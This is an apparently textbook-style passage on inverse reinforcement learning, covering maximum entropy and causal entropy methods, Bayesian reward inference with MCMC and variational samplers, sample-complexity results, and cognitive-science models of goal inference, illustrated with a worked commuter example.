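1. Backward pass. Set $Z(s)=1$ everywhere. Then repeatedly compute $Z(s,a)=e^{r(s)}\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)Z(s')$ and $Z(s)=\sum_aZ(s,a)$. After $N$ rounds, $Z(s)$ is the sum of the exponentiated rewards of all $N$-step continuations from $s$.
2. Take $\pi(a\mid s)=Z(s,a)/Z(s)$ as the probability of each action.
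3. Forward pass. Start from the initial state, push probability forward through $\pi$ and the transitions, and add up the expected visits to each state.
4. Multiply the visits by the state features to get the expected features, move $\theta$ a small step along $\tilde f-\mathbb{E}_\theta[f]$, and return to step 1.

Steps 1 to 3 are the inner loop. Later work replaces the linear reward with a neural network and keeps the same passes.

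### The commuter's weights

Her weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ penalise time and tolls, so $\theta=(-w_1,-w_2)$ and the gradient with respect to the weights is the expected feature averages minus the observed ones. With both weights at zero, each route has probability one third, which gives an average time of 3.167 (in tens of minutes) and 0.333 tolls per trip. The recorded averages are 2.65 and 0.5, so the first gradient is $(0.517,-0.167)$ per trip. The first step makes the toll weight negative, as if she liked tolls, because she pays the toll more often than a driver choosing routes at random would. After that step, of size 1, the time penalty alone is enough to make the motorway popular. Its probability under the model is now 58%, against 50% in the record, so the toll weight starts to rise.

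The fitted weights are $w_1=0.924$ and $w_2=0.701$. With only three routes and two features, we can check them by hand. Four back-road trips for each scenic trip require $1.5\,w_1=\log 4$, and five motorway trips for every four on the back road require $w_1-w_2=\log(5/4)$. She dislikes a toll about as much as 7.6 minutes of driving.

The fitted model reproduces the recorded shares of 50% motorway, 40% back road and 10% scenic road, so on the old roads it predicts no better than a copied policy. Their predictions differ when conditions change. If the back road's travel time falls to 24 minutes, the fitted reward predicts about 39% motorway, 54% back road and 8% scenic road, while the copied policy still predicts 50%, 40% and 10%.

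### Taxi drivers in Pittsburgh

In the 2008 paper, Ziebart and colleagues tested the method on GPS traces they had collected from 25 taxi drivers over twelve weeks. They cut the traces, which covered more than 100,000 miles, into about 13,000 trips. They dropped roughly 30% as too short, too noisy or too full of loops, trained on a fifth of the rest and tested on 7,403 trips. Their road network had over 300,000 states (road segments) and 900,000 actions (transitions at intersections). Each trip had its own destination, but all trips shared one set of weights on 22 features, such as miles on each type of road and the number of hard left turns. To speed up the likelihood calculation, they compared each driven path only with a fixed class of reasonably good paths.

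Maximum entropy IRL was compared with maximum margin planning and an action-based model, which applies softmax to the optimal Q-values at each intersection. It was also compared with a baseline that used road speeds to predict the fastest route, without learning.

| Model | Distance matched | Trips at least 90% matched | Mean log probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.38% | 43.12% | – |
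| Maximum margin | 75.29% | 46.56% | – |
| Action-based, likeliest path | 77.30% | 50.37% | −7.91 |
| Action-based, cheapest path | 77.74% | 50.75% | – |
| Maximum entropy | 78.79% | 52.98% | −6.85 |

The improvements are statistically significant but uneven in size. Learning a reward with a softmax choice model increases matched distance by about five points over the fastest route, and switching from the action-based model to maximum entropy adds one more. The log probabilities favour maximum entropy more clearly, but the paper describes them as scores on training paths in its text and on withheld paths in its table caption.

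Ziebart and colleagues attribute the action-based model's weaker results to label bias. Suppose three equally good paths lead from A to B, and two of them share the same first stretch of road. The action-based model splits probability evenly at the first fork, which gives the separate path 50% and the other two 25% each. On the return trip, the forks are in different places, so the percentages change. The maximum entropy model gives each path a probability of one third in both directions. The practical effect is less certain. Barnes, Abueg and colleagues (2023), in *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, compared the two kinds of model on far more data. With linear rewards, each exactly matched about 45.2% of driving routes.

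Unlike a single best route, a distribution over paths also lets us predict where a driver is heading. Bayes' theorem gives the probability of each destination from a prior over destinations and the first part of the trip. Ziebart and colleagues tested this on trips to five places around the city.

### When outcomes depend on chance

The taxi model assumed that a driver who turns left ends up on the left-hand road. When actions have uncertain results, a trajectory depends on luck as well as choice, and the 2008 model multiplies the two:

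$$p_\theta(\tau)\;\propto\;q(\tau)\,e^{\theta\cdot f(\tau)},\qquad q(\tau)=P(s_0)\prod_tP(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t).$$

Ziebart and colleagues derived this formula by assuming that chance has only a limited effect on behaviour. Snoswell, Singh and Ye (2020), in *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, later derived it without that assumption. Among all distributions over trajectories that match the features, it gives the one closest to $q$ in Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution departs from another. This distribution can still violate the true dynamics, because it can match the features partly by making favourable outcomes more probable than they are in the environment.

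For example, an agent might choose between a sure reward of 1 and a gamble with equal chances of 3 and −3, which has an expected reward of 0. The trajectory model gives the sure option a weight of $e^1\approx2.72$ and the gamble a weight of $\tfrac12e^3+\tfrac12e^{-3}\approx10.07$, so it predicts that the agent gambles 79% of the time. It also predicts that 99.8% of those gambles pay off, rather than half.

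The algorithm above adds another inconsistency. Its forward pass uses the true transition probabilities, under which half the gambles lose, so its expected features differ from those of the distribution it is supposed to fit. Snoswell and colleagues found that the published algorithms, and most public code based on them, compute these expected features only approximately. They give an exact method, whose running time grows linearly with the length of the longest demonstration, and report that it recovers rewards better in their experiments. The exact method does not remove the optimism, which comes from the model itself.

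Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, removed the optimism by fixing the transition probabilities and maximising only the randomness of the choices:

$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[-\sum_t\log\pi(a_t\mid s_t)\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t\phi(s_t,a_t)\Big]=\tilde f.$$

The objective is the causal entropy, in which no choice can depend on how later chances turn out.

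The softmax policy follows by working backwards. For given multipliers $\theta$, the agent maximises the expected sum of $\theta\cdot\phi(s_t,a_t)-\log\pi(a_t\mid s_t)$. At the last decision, write $Q(s,a)=\theta\cdot\phi(s,a)$ and maximise $\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\big[Q(s,a)-\log\pi(a\mid s)\big]$ over probabilities that sum to 1. The derivative condition makes $Q(s,a)-\log\pi(a\mid s)$ the same for every action, so $\pi(a\mid s)\propto e^{Q(s,a)}$, and substituting this back gives a maximum of $V(s)=\log\sum_ae^{Q(s,a)}$. One step earlier the problem has the same form, with the expected value of the next state added:

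$$Q(s,a)=\theta\cdot\phi(s,a)+\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)V(s'),\qquad\pi(a\mid s)=e^{Q(s,a)-V(s)}.$$

This is the soft Bellman equation with $\gamma=\alpha=1$. Rawat and Rust show that econometric models of dynamic choice lead to the same formulas.

The causal recursion averages $V(s')$ over the possible next states. The trajectory model instead uses $\log\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)e^{V(s')}$, which is never smaller than the average and grows with the spread of the outcomes, so it favours risky actions. It assigns the gamble a value of 2.31, whereas the causal model assigns it 0 and predicts that the agent gambles 27% of the time. With deterministic transitions, each action has only one possible next state, so the two models coincide and the taxi results still hold.

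Ziebart and colleagues also proved that, among policies for predicting the demonstrator's next action, the causal entropy policy has the smallest worst-case log loss over all behaviour consistent with the observed features. The trajectory version has no such guarantee. They tested the method by learning a cost function from five noisy attempts at hovering in a helicopter simulator. They generated these attempts by adding noise to an optimal controller, which is close to what the model assumes. The best controller for the learned cost did better than the demonstrations under the original cost, while maximum margin planning did poorly because no cost function made the noisy flights optimal.

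### How much data the fit needs

Ten trips don't determine the commuter's weights well. The usual large-sample formula gives standard errors of about 0.75 for $w_1$ and 1.16 for $w_2$. The estimated toll weight is therefore about 0.6 standard errors above zero, and the data are compatible with a commuter who likes tolls. A thousand trips in the same proportions would cut both standard errors by a factor of ten.

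Recent theory asks how fast such errors shrink in general, and there are two estimators to consider. Maximum likelihood looks for the reward whose soft-optimal policy gives the recorded actions the highest probability. The min-max formulation looks for the reward under which the demonstrations fall least short of the best policy,

$$\min_R\;\max_\pi\;\Big[J_R(\pi)+\alpha H(\pi)-\text{average observed return under }R\Big],$$

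where $H$ is the causal entropy. For linear rewards this is the dual of the causal entropy problem.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved that maximum likelihood and the min-max method agree given unlimited data, and agree on any finite dataset when transitions are deterministic. When transitions are random, they differ by a sum of terms $V(s_{t+1})-\mathbb{E}[V(s_{t+1})\mid s_t,a_t]$, which measure the demonstrator's luck. Suppose someone faces the choice above ten times, taking the sure reward seven times and the gamble three times, and let her reward be $\theta$ times the payoff. Maximum likelihood gives $\theta=\log(7/3)\approx0.85$ however the gambles turn out, but the min-max estimate depends on her winnings. If all three gambles pay, her average payoff is 1.6, which no policy can match in expectation, so $\theta$ grows to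 whatever limit the analyst has set. If only one pays, the average is 0.4 and $\theta\approx-0.41$, which implies that she prefers lower payoffs. Luck averages out in large samples but can dominate the estimate when demonstrations are scarce.

This favours likelihood, but likelihood is hard to maximise because it is not concave in general under stochastic dynamics, while the min-max problem stays convex. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove their fast rates for the min-max estimator with linear rewards. The squared error in the weights, scaled by the curvature of the loss, and the excess KL divergence from the demonstrator's trajectories both shrink as $1/n$ in the number of demonstrations $n$. Earlier bounds on the excess loss shrank only as $1/\sqrt n$. The new bounds hold even if no reward in the class fits the demonstrator exactly and the demonstrations don't cover every state. They do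 require enough data and features whose effects on behaviour can be distinguished.

When the dynamics are deterministic and the model is correct, a lower bound of order $\alpha d/n$, where $d$ is the number of weights, shows that no estimator can do much better. When the dynamics are stochastic, the min-max error can exceed that bound. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour expect that maximum likelihood could close this gap, but nobody knows how to compute it reliably. Whether any estimator is both statistically optimal and computationally tractable remains open, even for small tabular problems.

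These rates assume that the analyst has the right features. Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, dropped that assumption and allowed any reward whose soft Q-values vary smoothly with the state. They first estimate the policy by behavioural cloning. Every reward that produces a policy $\pi$ has the form

$$R(s,a)=\alpha\log\pi(a\mid s)+g(s)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[g(s')\mid s,a]$$

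for some function $g$ of the state, so they choose the $g$ that makes the reward smallest in mean square over the states and actions the demonstrator visits. The terms in $g$ are potential shaping, so the choice is a convention.

With $N$ recorded steps, a $k$-dimensional state and smoothness $b$ (roughly, the number of derivatives the Q-values have), the squared error shrinks as $N^{-2b/(2b+k)}$ up to logarithmic factors. Belomestny and colleagues prove a lower bound with the same exponent. For $b=2$, cutting the squared error tenfold takes about 32 times as much data in two dimensions and about 3,200 times as much in ten. With a linear reward and the right features, it takes ten times as much in either case. Both papers are theoretical, and neither shows that real demonstrators fit the softmax model well enough for the constants to matter.

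### Where the method fails

The sum $Z$ can be infinite. On a road graph without discounting, it includes paths that loop for any number of steps before reaching the destination. If each junction offers three onward roads, each with a reward of $-c$, there are roughly $3^n$ paths of $n$ steps, each with weight $e^{-cn}$. The sum then converges only if $3e^{-c}<1$, that is, if $c$ exceeds about 1.1, so a reward of $-1$ per road is too close to zero. In a general graph, the condition is that the largest eigenvalue of the matrix with entries $e^{R(s,s')}$, leaving out the destination, is below 1. Ziebart and colleagues noted in 2008 that the best-fitting weights always satisfy this condition when the demonstrations reach their destination, but the search can try weights that violate it. Barnes and colleagues saw large spikes in the loss when rewards came too close to zero, and controlled them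 with careful starting values, learning rates and stopping rules.

Missing features cause a less obvious failure. If the observer leaves tolls out of the commuter's model, the fitted cost of time drops from 0.924 to 0.565, because her trips on the slower, free back road now look like indifference to delay. The model then predicts the back road for 31% of trips instead of 40%. Observing more trips in the same proportions would not correct this error.

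The noise model can also be wrong. Suppose a second back road opens beside the first, equally long and also free. Under the fitted reward, the model now predicts that she takes one of the two back roads on 57% of trips and the motorway on 36%, down from 50%, although the new road is no better than the old one. A person would probably treat the two back roads as one option. The model gives equally rewarding paths equal probability, which Ziebart and colleagues counted as an advantage over the action-based model. Whether it is an advantage depends on whether the driver sees the paths as distinct.

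Softmax choice also assumes that worse mistakes are rarer, so an odd choice is evidence about how much its drawbacks matter. This is why the single scenic trip has a large effect on the commuter's weights. With that trip, a toll is worth 7.6 minutes, and a second scenic trip would reduce this to 5.2. Without any scenic trips, no finite weights maximise the likelihood. Both weights grow without limit while their difference stays at 0.22, and the value of a toll approaches ten minutes. A penalty on large weights keeps them finite, but the analyst must then choose its strength.

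## Bayesian inference over rewards and goals

A penalty on large weights amounts to a prior belief that moderate weights are more plausible than enormous ones. Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, made such beliefs explicit. Their method starts with a probability distribution over reward functions, updates it on the demonstrations, and keeps the whole distribution instead of picking one reward function.

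### The posterior for the commuter

Let $P(R)$ be the prior probability of a reward function and $D$ the recorded state-action pairs. Bayes' theorem gives the posterior

$$P(R\mid D)\;\propto\;P(R)\prod_{(s,a)\in D}\frac{\exp\big(\beta Q^*(s,a;R)\big)}{\sum_{a'}\exp\big(\beta Q^*(s,a';R)\big)}.$$

The likelihood of the demonstrations given a reward $R$ is the product of the softmax probabilities of the observed choices, computed from the optimal Q-values for $R$. Multiplying these probabilities assumes that the demonstrator follows a fixed policy, so that her choices are independent given her reward. The parameter $\beta$ represents how confident the observer is that she chooses well. Unlike Ng and Russell's linear programme, this method does not require the observer to know her complete policy.

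Suppose we know that the commuter's time weight is $w_1=0.924$, and that a toll is worth either 5 minutes to her ($w_2=0.462$) or 15 minutes ($w_2=1.386$), with equal prior probability. The two hypotheses predict these choices:

| Value of a toll | Motorway | Back road | Scenic road |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 56% | 35% | 9% |
| 15 minutes | 34% | 53% | 13% |

Raising these probabilities to the powers 5, 4 and 1 and multiplying gives about 0.000075 for the first hypothesis and 0.000045 for the second. After ten trips, the posterior is about 62% for 5 minutes and 38% for 15. Reaching 95% for 5 minutes would take about sixty trips in the same proportions.

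This uncertainty matters if the toll doubles. She would then take the motorway on 44% of trips under the first hypothesis and 11% under the second, for a posterior-weighted average of 32%. The maximum likelihood weights from the previous section give nearly the same prediction, 33%, but do not show that the true figure could be 11%.

### What the prior does, and which reward to report

Ramachandran and Amir choose the prior over rewards to suit the problem. A uniform prior over a bounded range suits an observer who knows only that range. If most states probably have little reward, a Gaussian or Laplace prior centred on zero is better. For tasks with a few goals, they suggest a Beta prior, which puts most of its probability near the two ends of the range.

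The Laplace prior is proportional to $e^{-|r|/2\sigma}$ for each state's reward $r$, so it lowers the log posterior in proportion to the sum of absolute rewards. Ng and Russell's linear programme contains the same penalty. Ramachandran and Amir state that the programme's solution is the most probable reward under a Laplace prior when the demonstrator is optimal and the observer knows her whole policy. A Gaussian prior penalises squared rewards instead, which shrinks them all but rarely makes any exactly zero.

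Choi and Kim (2011), in *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, extended this correspondence to most of the methods then in use. Maximum a posteriori (MAP) inference finds the single most probable reward given the demonstrations. They replaced the likelihood with the exponential of any measure of how well a reward fits the demonstrations. Maximum entropy IRL then corresponds to a uniform prior with the path likelihood. Maximum margin planning, without its loss term, corresponds to a Gaussian prior with a measure of fit based on how far the demonstrator's return falls short of the best possible return.

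Ramachandran and Amir preferred to report the posterior mean reward. They proved that the optimal policy for this reward has the smallest expected shortfall over the posterior, using the same linearity that Lazzati and Metelli later used for centroids. Choi and Kim object that the mean averages over many rewards that contradict the behaviour. Their example is a chain of five states with a true reward of 0.1 at the left end and 1 at the right end. One action moves right 60% of the time and left otherwise, and the other jumps to the left end. The optimal policy for the true reward always tries to move right, and the data include this action in every state. Even with a prior centred on the true rewards, the optimal policy for the posterior mean stays at the left end, whereas the most probable reward gives the correct policy.

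These results are compatible because the mean does best on average over the rewards the observer still considers possible, without necessarily agreeing with the demonstrator in each state. Choi and Kim's gridworld results are also more mixed than their conclusion. When both methods used the true Gaussian prior, the most probable reward led to smaller shortfalls in all four settings where both could run (0.16 to 0.77, against 0.50 to 2.21 for the mean). But with a uniform prior, the most probable reward was further from the true weights than the mean in all four. Either point estimate also discards the uncertainty that was the reason for using a posterior.

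### Label bias

In sequential decisions, using $Q^*$ in the likelihood causes the label bias that Ziebart and colleagues found in the action-based taxi model. In their example, three paths are equally good and two of them share a stretch. The optimal value of that stretch is a maximum over the paths that continue from it, so it doesn't depend on how many of them are good. If a driver uses the three paths equally often, she takes the shared stretch two thirds of the time, and the observer wrongly concludes that it is better by $\log 2\approx0.69$ units of reward.

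It may seem that the fault lies in normalising the probabilities at each fork, but a path-level model can do that too. With certain outcomes and no discounting, its action probabilities are $\pi(a\mid s)=\exp\big(r(s,a)+V(s')-V(s)\big)$, where $V$ is the soft value. Multiplying them along a path makes every intermediate $V$ cancel:

$$\prod_t\pi(a_t\mid s_t)=\exp\Big(\sum_t r(s_t,a_t)-V(s_0)\Big),$$

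taking the value at the destination as zero. The probability of a path then depends only on its total reward. The log-sum-exp in $V$ gives the shared stretch the extra 0.69, which produces the two-to-one split at the fork. The maximum in $Q^*$ leaves nothing to cancel in this way. Most Bayesian methods nevertheless use $Q^*$.

### Sampling by a random walk

With more than a few hypotheses, nobody can list all the rewards and add up their probabilities. Ramachandran and Amir instead draw samples from the posterior with a Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) method, a random walk that visits each reward in proportion to its probability. Their version, PolicyWalk, moves over a grid of reward vectors:

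1. Start from a random reward vector and compute its optimal policy.
2. Propose a neighbouring reward vector, which differs slightly from the current one.
3. Evaluate the current policy under the proposed reward. If some action now beats the policy's own, re-plan, starting from the old policy.
4. Move to the proposed reward with probability $\min(1,\,p_{\text{new}}/p_{\text{old}})$, where $p$ is the posterior density, and otherwise stay put. Return to step 2.

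Only the ratio of densities matters, so the unknown normalising constant drops out. Starting from the old policy saves time because a small change in reward usually changes few actions.

Ramachandran and Amir proved that with $N$ states and a uniform prior, the walk comes within $\varepsilon$ of the posterior in $O(N^2\log(1/\varepsilon))$ steps, provided the largest possible reward shrinks like $1/N$. This condition matters if $\beta$ stays fixed, because smaller rewards then make the assumed demonstrator more random. For large $N$, the theorem therefore covers people who choose almost at random. Ramachandran and Amir regard the condition as harmless because one can rescale the rewards afterwards.

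The experiments used random MDPs with 10 to 1,000 states. The demonstrator was either a learner stopped before it reached the optimal policy or an agent that planned only a limited number of steps ahead. The Bayesian method recovered more accurate rewards and better policies than Ng and Russell's algorithm, which assumes an optimal demonstrator.

Each sampling step can still require solving a planning problem. According to Rawat and Rust, evaluating one policy exactly takes on the order of $|S|^3$ operations, or about $10^{12}$ for 10,000 states, and a sampler may need thousands of evaluations. Choi and Kim report no sampler results for their larger gridworlds, which have 576 and 1,024 reward weights.

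### Gaussian-process rewards

A separate limit of the early methods was the linear reward. Levine, Popović and Koltun (2011), in *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes*, replaced it with a Gaussian process, a prior over functions under which the values at any set of points have a joint normal distribution. A kernel sets how strongly the rewards of two states with features $x$ and $x'$ vary together:

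$$k(x,x')=b\,\exp\Big(-\tfrac12\sum_j\lambda_j(x_j-x'_j)^2\Big).$$

States with similar features get similar rewards. The method learns the scale $b$ and the relevance $\lambda_j$ of each feature along with the rewards, and a feature with $\lambda_j$ near zero has almost no effect on the reward. Levine and colleagues used the path-level likelihood. They stored rewards at a limited set of points because the computation needed to invert the kernel matrix grows with the cube of the number of points.

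One test used a 32×32 grid containing coloured objects. A state was good if it lay within three cells of one colour and two cells of another, bad if it was near only the first, and neutral elsewhere. No weighted sum of the distances can express this pattern. With 16 or more demonstrations of eight steps each, the learned rewards led to policies as good as those from the true reward. In a driving simulator, people demonstrated driving as fast as possible except near police vehicles. The method learned this rule more accurately than linear maximum entropy IRL, and its advantage in synthetic tests was largest on new stretches of highway. Levine and colleagues say that they chose these tasks to be hard for linear methods, and that maximum entropy IRL should do about as well when good linear features are available. Their method uses a Bayesian prior but returns only the most likely reward, not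 a full posterior.

### Variational inference and working from Q-values

Variational inference replaces sampling with optimisation. The analyst picks a convenient family of distributions, usually normal ones, and adjusts its parameters until it is as close as possible to the posterior. Chan and van der Schaar (2021), in *Scalable Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used this approach in a method called AVRIL. One neural network outputs a mean and variance for the reward of each state or state-action pair, which together define a distribution $q$. A second network outputs Q-values. AVRIL trains both at once by maximising, over recorded steps $(s,a,s',a')$,

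$$\sum\Big[\log\frac{e^{\beta Q(s,a)}}{\sum_be^{\beta Q(s,b)}}-\mathrm{KL}\big(q(R)\,\Vert\,P(R)\big)+\lambda\log q\big(Q(s,a)-\gamma Q(s',a')\big)\Big].$$

The first term favours Q-values that predict the recorded actions, and on its own it would be behavioural cloning. The KL term keeps the reward distribution close to the prior. The last term links the two networks by requiring the reward implied by the Q-values to be likely under $q$. The method needs only recorded data and does not solve a planning problem.

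Chan and van der Schaar applied AVRIL to intensive-care records to predict whether doctors ventilated a patient and, in a harder version of the task, whether they also gave antibiotics. They report that AVRIL had the highest accuracy and precision of the methods compared. The inferred reward for ventilation rose as blood oxygen fell below the unit's average, which makes medical sense. But agreement with doctors' actions tests the policy, and nobody knows the doctors' true reward, so these data can't show whether AVRIL's uncertainty about the reward is accurate.

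Bajgar, Abate and colleagues (2024), in *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, checked it on a problem small enough for accurate sampling. Their sampler, ValueWalk, proposes Q-values instead of rewards. Getting from rewards to optimal Q-values means planning, but the reverse takes one line of arithmetic:

$$R(s,a)=Q^*(s,a)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[\max_{a'}Q^*(s',a')\big].$$

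The implied reward goes into the prior and the Q-values into the likelihood. The calculation is also easy to differentiate, so the sampler can use gradients to take long steps. The time per effective sample, which allows for the similarity of neighbouring samples, grows far less with the grid than PolicyWalk's does:

| States | PolicyWalk (seconds) | ValueWalk (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.86 | 0.20 |
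| 36 | 9.00 | 0.71 |
| 144 | 246.43 | 0.77 |

The two samplers agreed on the nine-state grid, but AVRIL's distribution was much too narrow and assigned extremely low probability to the true rewards of the goal and the hazard. This happened because AVRIL learns a single Q-function and ties the rewards to it, which ignores all uncertainty about the Q-values. AVRIL is still faster, training in one to five minutes on three standard control tasks where ValueWalk took between 2 and 19 hours.

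*Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026) describes QVIRL, the latest attempt to combine speed with reliable uncertainty estimates. QVIRL fits a joint normal distribution to the optimal Q-values, including the correlations between them, and uses the equation above to derive the rewards. The maximum of several normal variables is not normal, so the method combines them two at a time and approximates each result with a normal distribution. The main test used 100 random 8×8 gridworlds, with five demonstrations of five steps in each. Returns are scaled from 0 for random behaviour to 100 for the optimal policy.

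| Method | True rewards inside the 90% interval | Return |
|---|---|---|
| ValueWalk | 89% | 75.4 |
| QVIRL | 90% | 70.8 |
| AVRIL | 52% | −22.2 |

QVIRL also learned to play two Atari games from raw pixels, which no Bayesian IRL method had done before. It scored 19.7 on Pong and 701 on Space Invaders, compared with 20.0 and 740 for IQ-Learn, an imitation method that gives no posterior. When the learner could choose the starting state of the next demonstration, using QVIRL's uncertainty to choose worked almost as well as using ValueWalk's, while AVRIL stopped improving after ten requests. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also found AVRIL's uncertainty unreliable for choosing demonstrations, but the two teams overlap, so this is not independent confirmation.

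Using the posterior to choose a cautious policy worked less well. In the gridworlds, a policy optimised for the worst tenth of QVIRL's posterior had a true return of 66.9, against 70.8 for the ordinary policy, and hardly improved the worst cases (49.7 against 49.0). A posterior can also provide guarantees about a policy's performance. Michini and How's *Bayesian Nonparametric Inverse Reinforcement Learning* uses one to divide demonstrations among several simpler rewards.

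### A wrong rationality coefficient

The gridworld demonstrators chose actions by the softmax rule with $\beta=2$, which is the kind of behaviour the methods assume. Good calibration in this setting shows that the approximation is accurate, but it does not show that the intervals would be well calibrated for a person whose $\beta$ is unknown.

Assuming the wrong $\beta$ can make an observer confident in the wrong reward, as the commuter example shows. Suppose the true value of a toll to her is 7.6 minutes, her true $\beta$ is 1, and an observer has a hundred trips in the recorded proportions. The observer knows $w_1$ and considers two values for a toll, 7.6 and 10 minutes. If the observer assumes $\beta=1$, the data are about 1.9 times as likely under the true value as under 10 minutes. If the observer assumes $\beta=5$, they are more than two million times as likely under 10 minutes. This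 is because a highly consistent driver would split her trips between the motorway and the back road only if the two were almost equally good, and a toll worth 10 minutes makes them exactly equal. With $\beta=5$, more trips in the same proportions would make the observer even more confident in the wrong value.

Underestimating her consistency, with $\beta=0.2$, gives a best-fitting toll weight of about $-1.9$, which implausibly implies that she would drive an extra twenty minutes to pay a toll. This happens because a driver that erratic would use the motorway half the time only if she found it far better than the alternatives.

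A wrong $\beta$ distorts the inferred reward because the reward's scale is fixed. If both weights were free and the prior were flat, a wrong $\beta$ would multiply them by a constant without changing their ratio. Any prior with a definite width limits this rescaling, so $\beta$ needs its own prior or separate evidence. Neither helps if the demonstrator is careful about some decisions and careless about others, because no single $\beta$ then describes her.

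### How people infer one another's goals

Cognitive scientists use the same calculation as a theory of how people understand each other. In this theory, called Bayesian inverse planning, an observer assumes that another person plans sensibly and infers what she wants from her movements. The observer usually infers a goal from a short list rather than a complete reward function.

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action Understanding as Inverse Planning*, showed adults animations of an agent moving through simple mazes with a few marked goals. Participants judged which goal the agent was pursuing, sometimes partway along the path and sometimes in retrospect. The paper compared these judgements with the predictions of several models, including a planner with one fixed goal, a planner whose goal could change along the way, a planner with subgoals, and a rule based only on the latest movement.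 The changing-goal planner's predictions correlated with participants' average ratings at above 0.9. The fixed-goal planner did worse because it could not easily explain an agent that turned back.

*Rational Quantitative Attribution of Beliefs, Desires and Percepts in Human Mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger, Saxe and colleagues, 2017) extended goal inference to include beliefs. In one scenario, a student looks for lunch on a campus with two parking spots for food trucks, one of them hidden behind a building. She walks past the Korean truck, sees the Lebanese truck around the corner, and goes back to the Korean one. Observers conclude that she likes Mexican food best and had hoped to find a Mexican truck, although none appears in the scene. The full model's inferences about both desires and beliefs correlated above 0.9 with observers' average ratings. It outperformed a version in which the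 student always knows where the trucks are, a version in which walking costs nothing, and a model based on features of her motion.

Costs such as the effort of walking are central to the naive utility calculus, a proposal by Jara-Ettinger, Gweon, Schulz and colleagues (2016) that even young children expect people to weigh rewards against costs. It implies that the effort people make to reach a goal shows how much they value it, as the commuter's tolls do. In an experiment by Liu, Ullman, Tenenbaum and colleagues (2017), ten-month-old infants watched a character clear a higher barrier to reach one partner than to reach another, and then seemed to expect the character to prefer the first partner.

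All these models assume that the agent plans fully and chooses its actions with some noise. People often fail more systematically, by not thinking far enough ahead. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann, Silver and colleagues, 2020) models an agent that searches for a limited time, acts on a partial plan and then searches again. If such an agent wastes a key on the wrong door, the observer can attribute the mistake to the short search and still infer which treasure the agent wanted. The paper's algorithm extends its hypothetical plans only as it observes new actions, and it inferred goals more accurately than Bayesian IRL baselines, including from failed attempts.

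Researchers also compare language models with inverse planning. *MMToM-QA* (Jin, Wu, Cao and colleagues, 2024) tests whether models can infer the goals and beliefs of people searching for objects in a home, shown in video and text. The language models tested were much less accurate than humans and also less accurate than a system that used a language model inside a Bayesian inverse planner. In *AutoToM* (2025), Zhang, Jin, Jia and colleagues had a language model also propose the planning model's variables, which removed much of the hand design. Newer models have since replaced the ones in these tests, so the size of the gap today is uncertain, but the advantage of adding an explicit planner was measured using models of the same generation.

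The psychological evidence is limited because the experiments use simple scenes with a handful of goals, visible costs and no distractions. The experimenter also supplies the list of hypotheses, whereas in ordinary life coming up with them is much of the problem. The correlations compare a model, usually with fitted parameters, to ratings averaged over people, so they can't show that any individual carries out the calculation. Observers might also infer goals without reasoning about planning, since in a simple maze they can use the direction of movement as a cue. The food-truck study tested motion features directly, but a richer set of learned cues might still match the ratings. The strongest evidence that observers reason about planning comes from scenes where the same movement should lead to different inferences, such as a detour round a solid wall and the same detour when the wall has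 a gap.

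## Neural network rewards and the cost of the inner loop

Most IRL methods, from feature matching to PolicyWalk, have an inner loop. To compare a new candidate reward with the demonstrations, they must first solve a planning or reinforcement learning problem to find out how an agent with that reward would behave.

### What the inner loop costs

Value iteration solves a small MDP by applying the Bellman equation to every state until the values settle. According to Rawat and Rust, one sweep takes on the order of $|A||S|^2$ operations, because each action in each state needs an average over every possible next state. With 1,000 states and 4 actions, this is 4 million operations. Each sweep multiplies the remaining error by at most $\gamma$. At $\gamma=0.99$, cutting the error to 1% of its starting size takes about $\log 0.01/\log 0.99\approx460$ sweeps, so 200 reward updates cost about

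$$4\times10^6\times460\times200\approx3.7\times10^{11}\ \text{operations}.$$

A laptop can do this in minutes at most, so at this size the inner loop is only a nuisance. With 100,000 states, the same calculation takes 10,000 times as long. If each action leads to a single next state, as on a road map, a sweep over 1,000 states takes about 4,000 operations instead of 4 million. Starting each calculation from the values found for the previous reward also reduces the number of sweeps needed.

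The inner loop is harder to solve for robots. An arm with seven joints has seven angles and seven velocities, and a grid with ten points for each would have $10^{14}$ states. The engineer often doesn't know the transition probabilities. The inner loop then requires a full reinforcement learning run, with real or simulated trials, for every reward the method tries.

### Passing the visitation difference through a network

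Neural networks remove the need to hand-design features for which a linear reward is adequate. Wulfmeier, Ondrúška and Posner (2015), in *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed that maximum entropy IRL needs almost no change to train one. Write $n_D(s)$ for the average number of visits to state $s$ in the demonstrations and $n_\theta(s)$ for the number the current model expects. The derivative of the log-likelihood with respect to the reward of $s$ is the difference between them, so the chain rule gives

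$$\nabla_\theta L=\sum_s\big(n_D(s)-n_\theta(s)\big)\,\nabla_\theta r_\theta(s).$$

At the start of the commuter's earlier fit, with both weights at zero, the differences are $+0.167$ for the motorway, $+0.067$ for the back road and $-0.233$ for the scenic road. Multiplying these by the derivatives of her linear reward gives the same first gradient, $(0.517,-0.167)$. With a neural network, only the derivatives change, and backpropagation computes them. Computing the differences still takes a backward and a forward pass through the MDP, so each network update requires solving the full planning problem.

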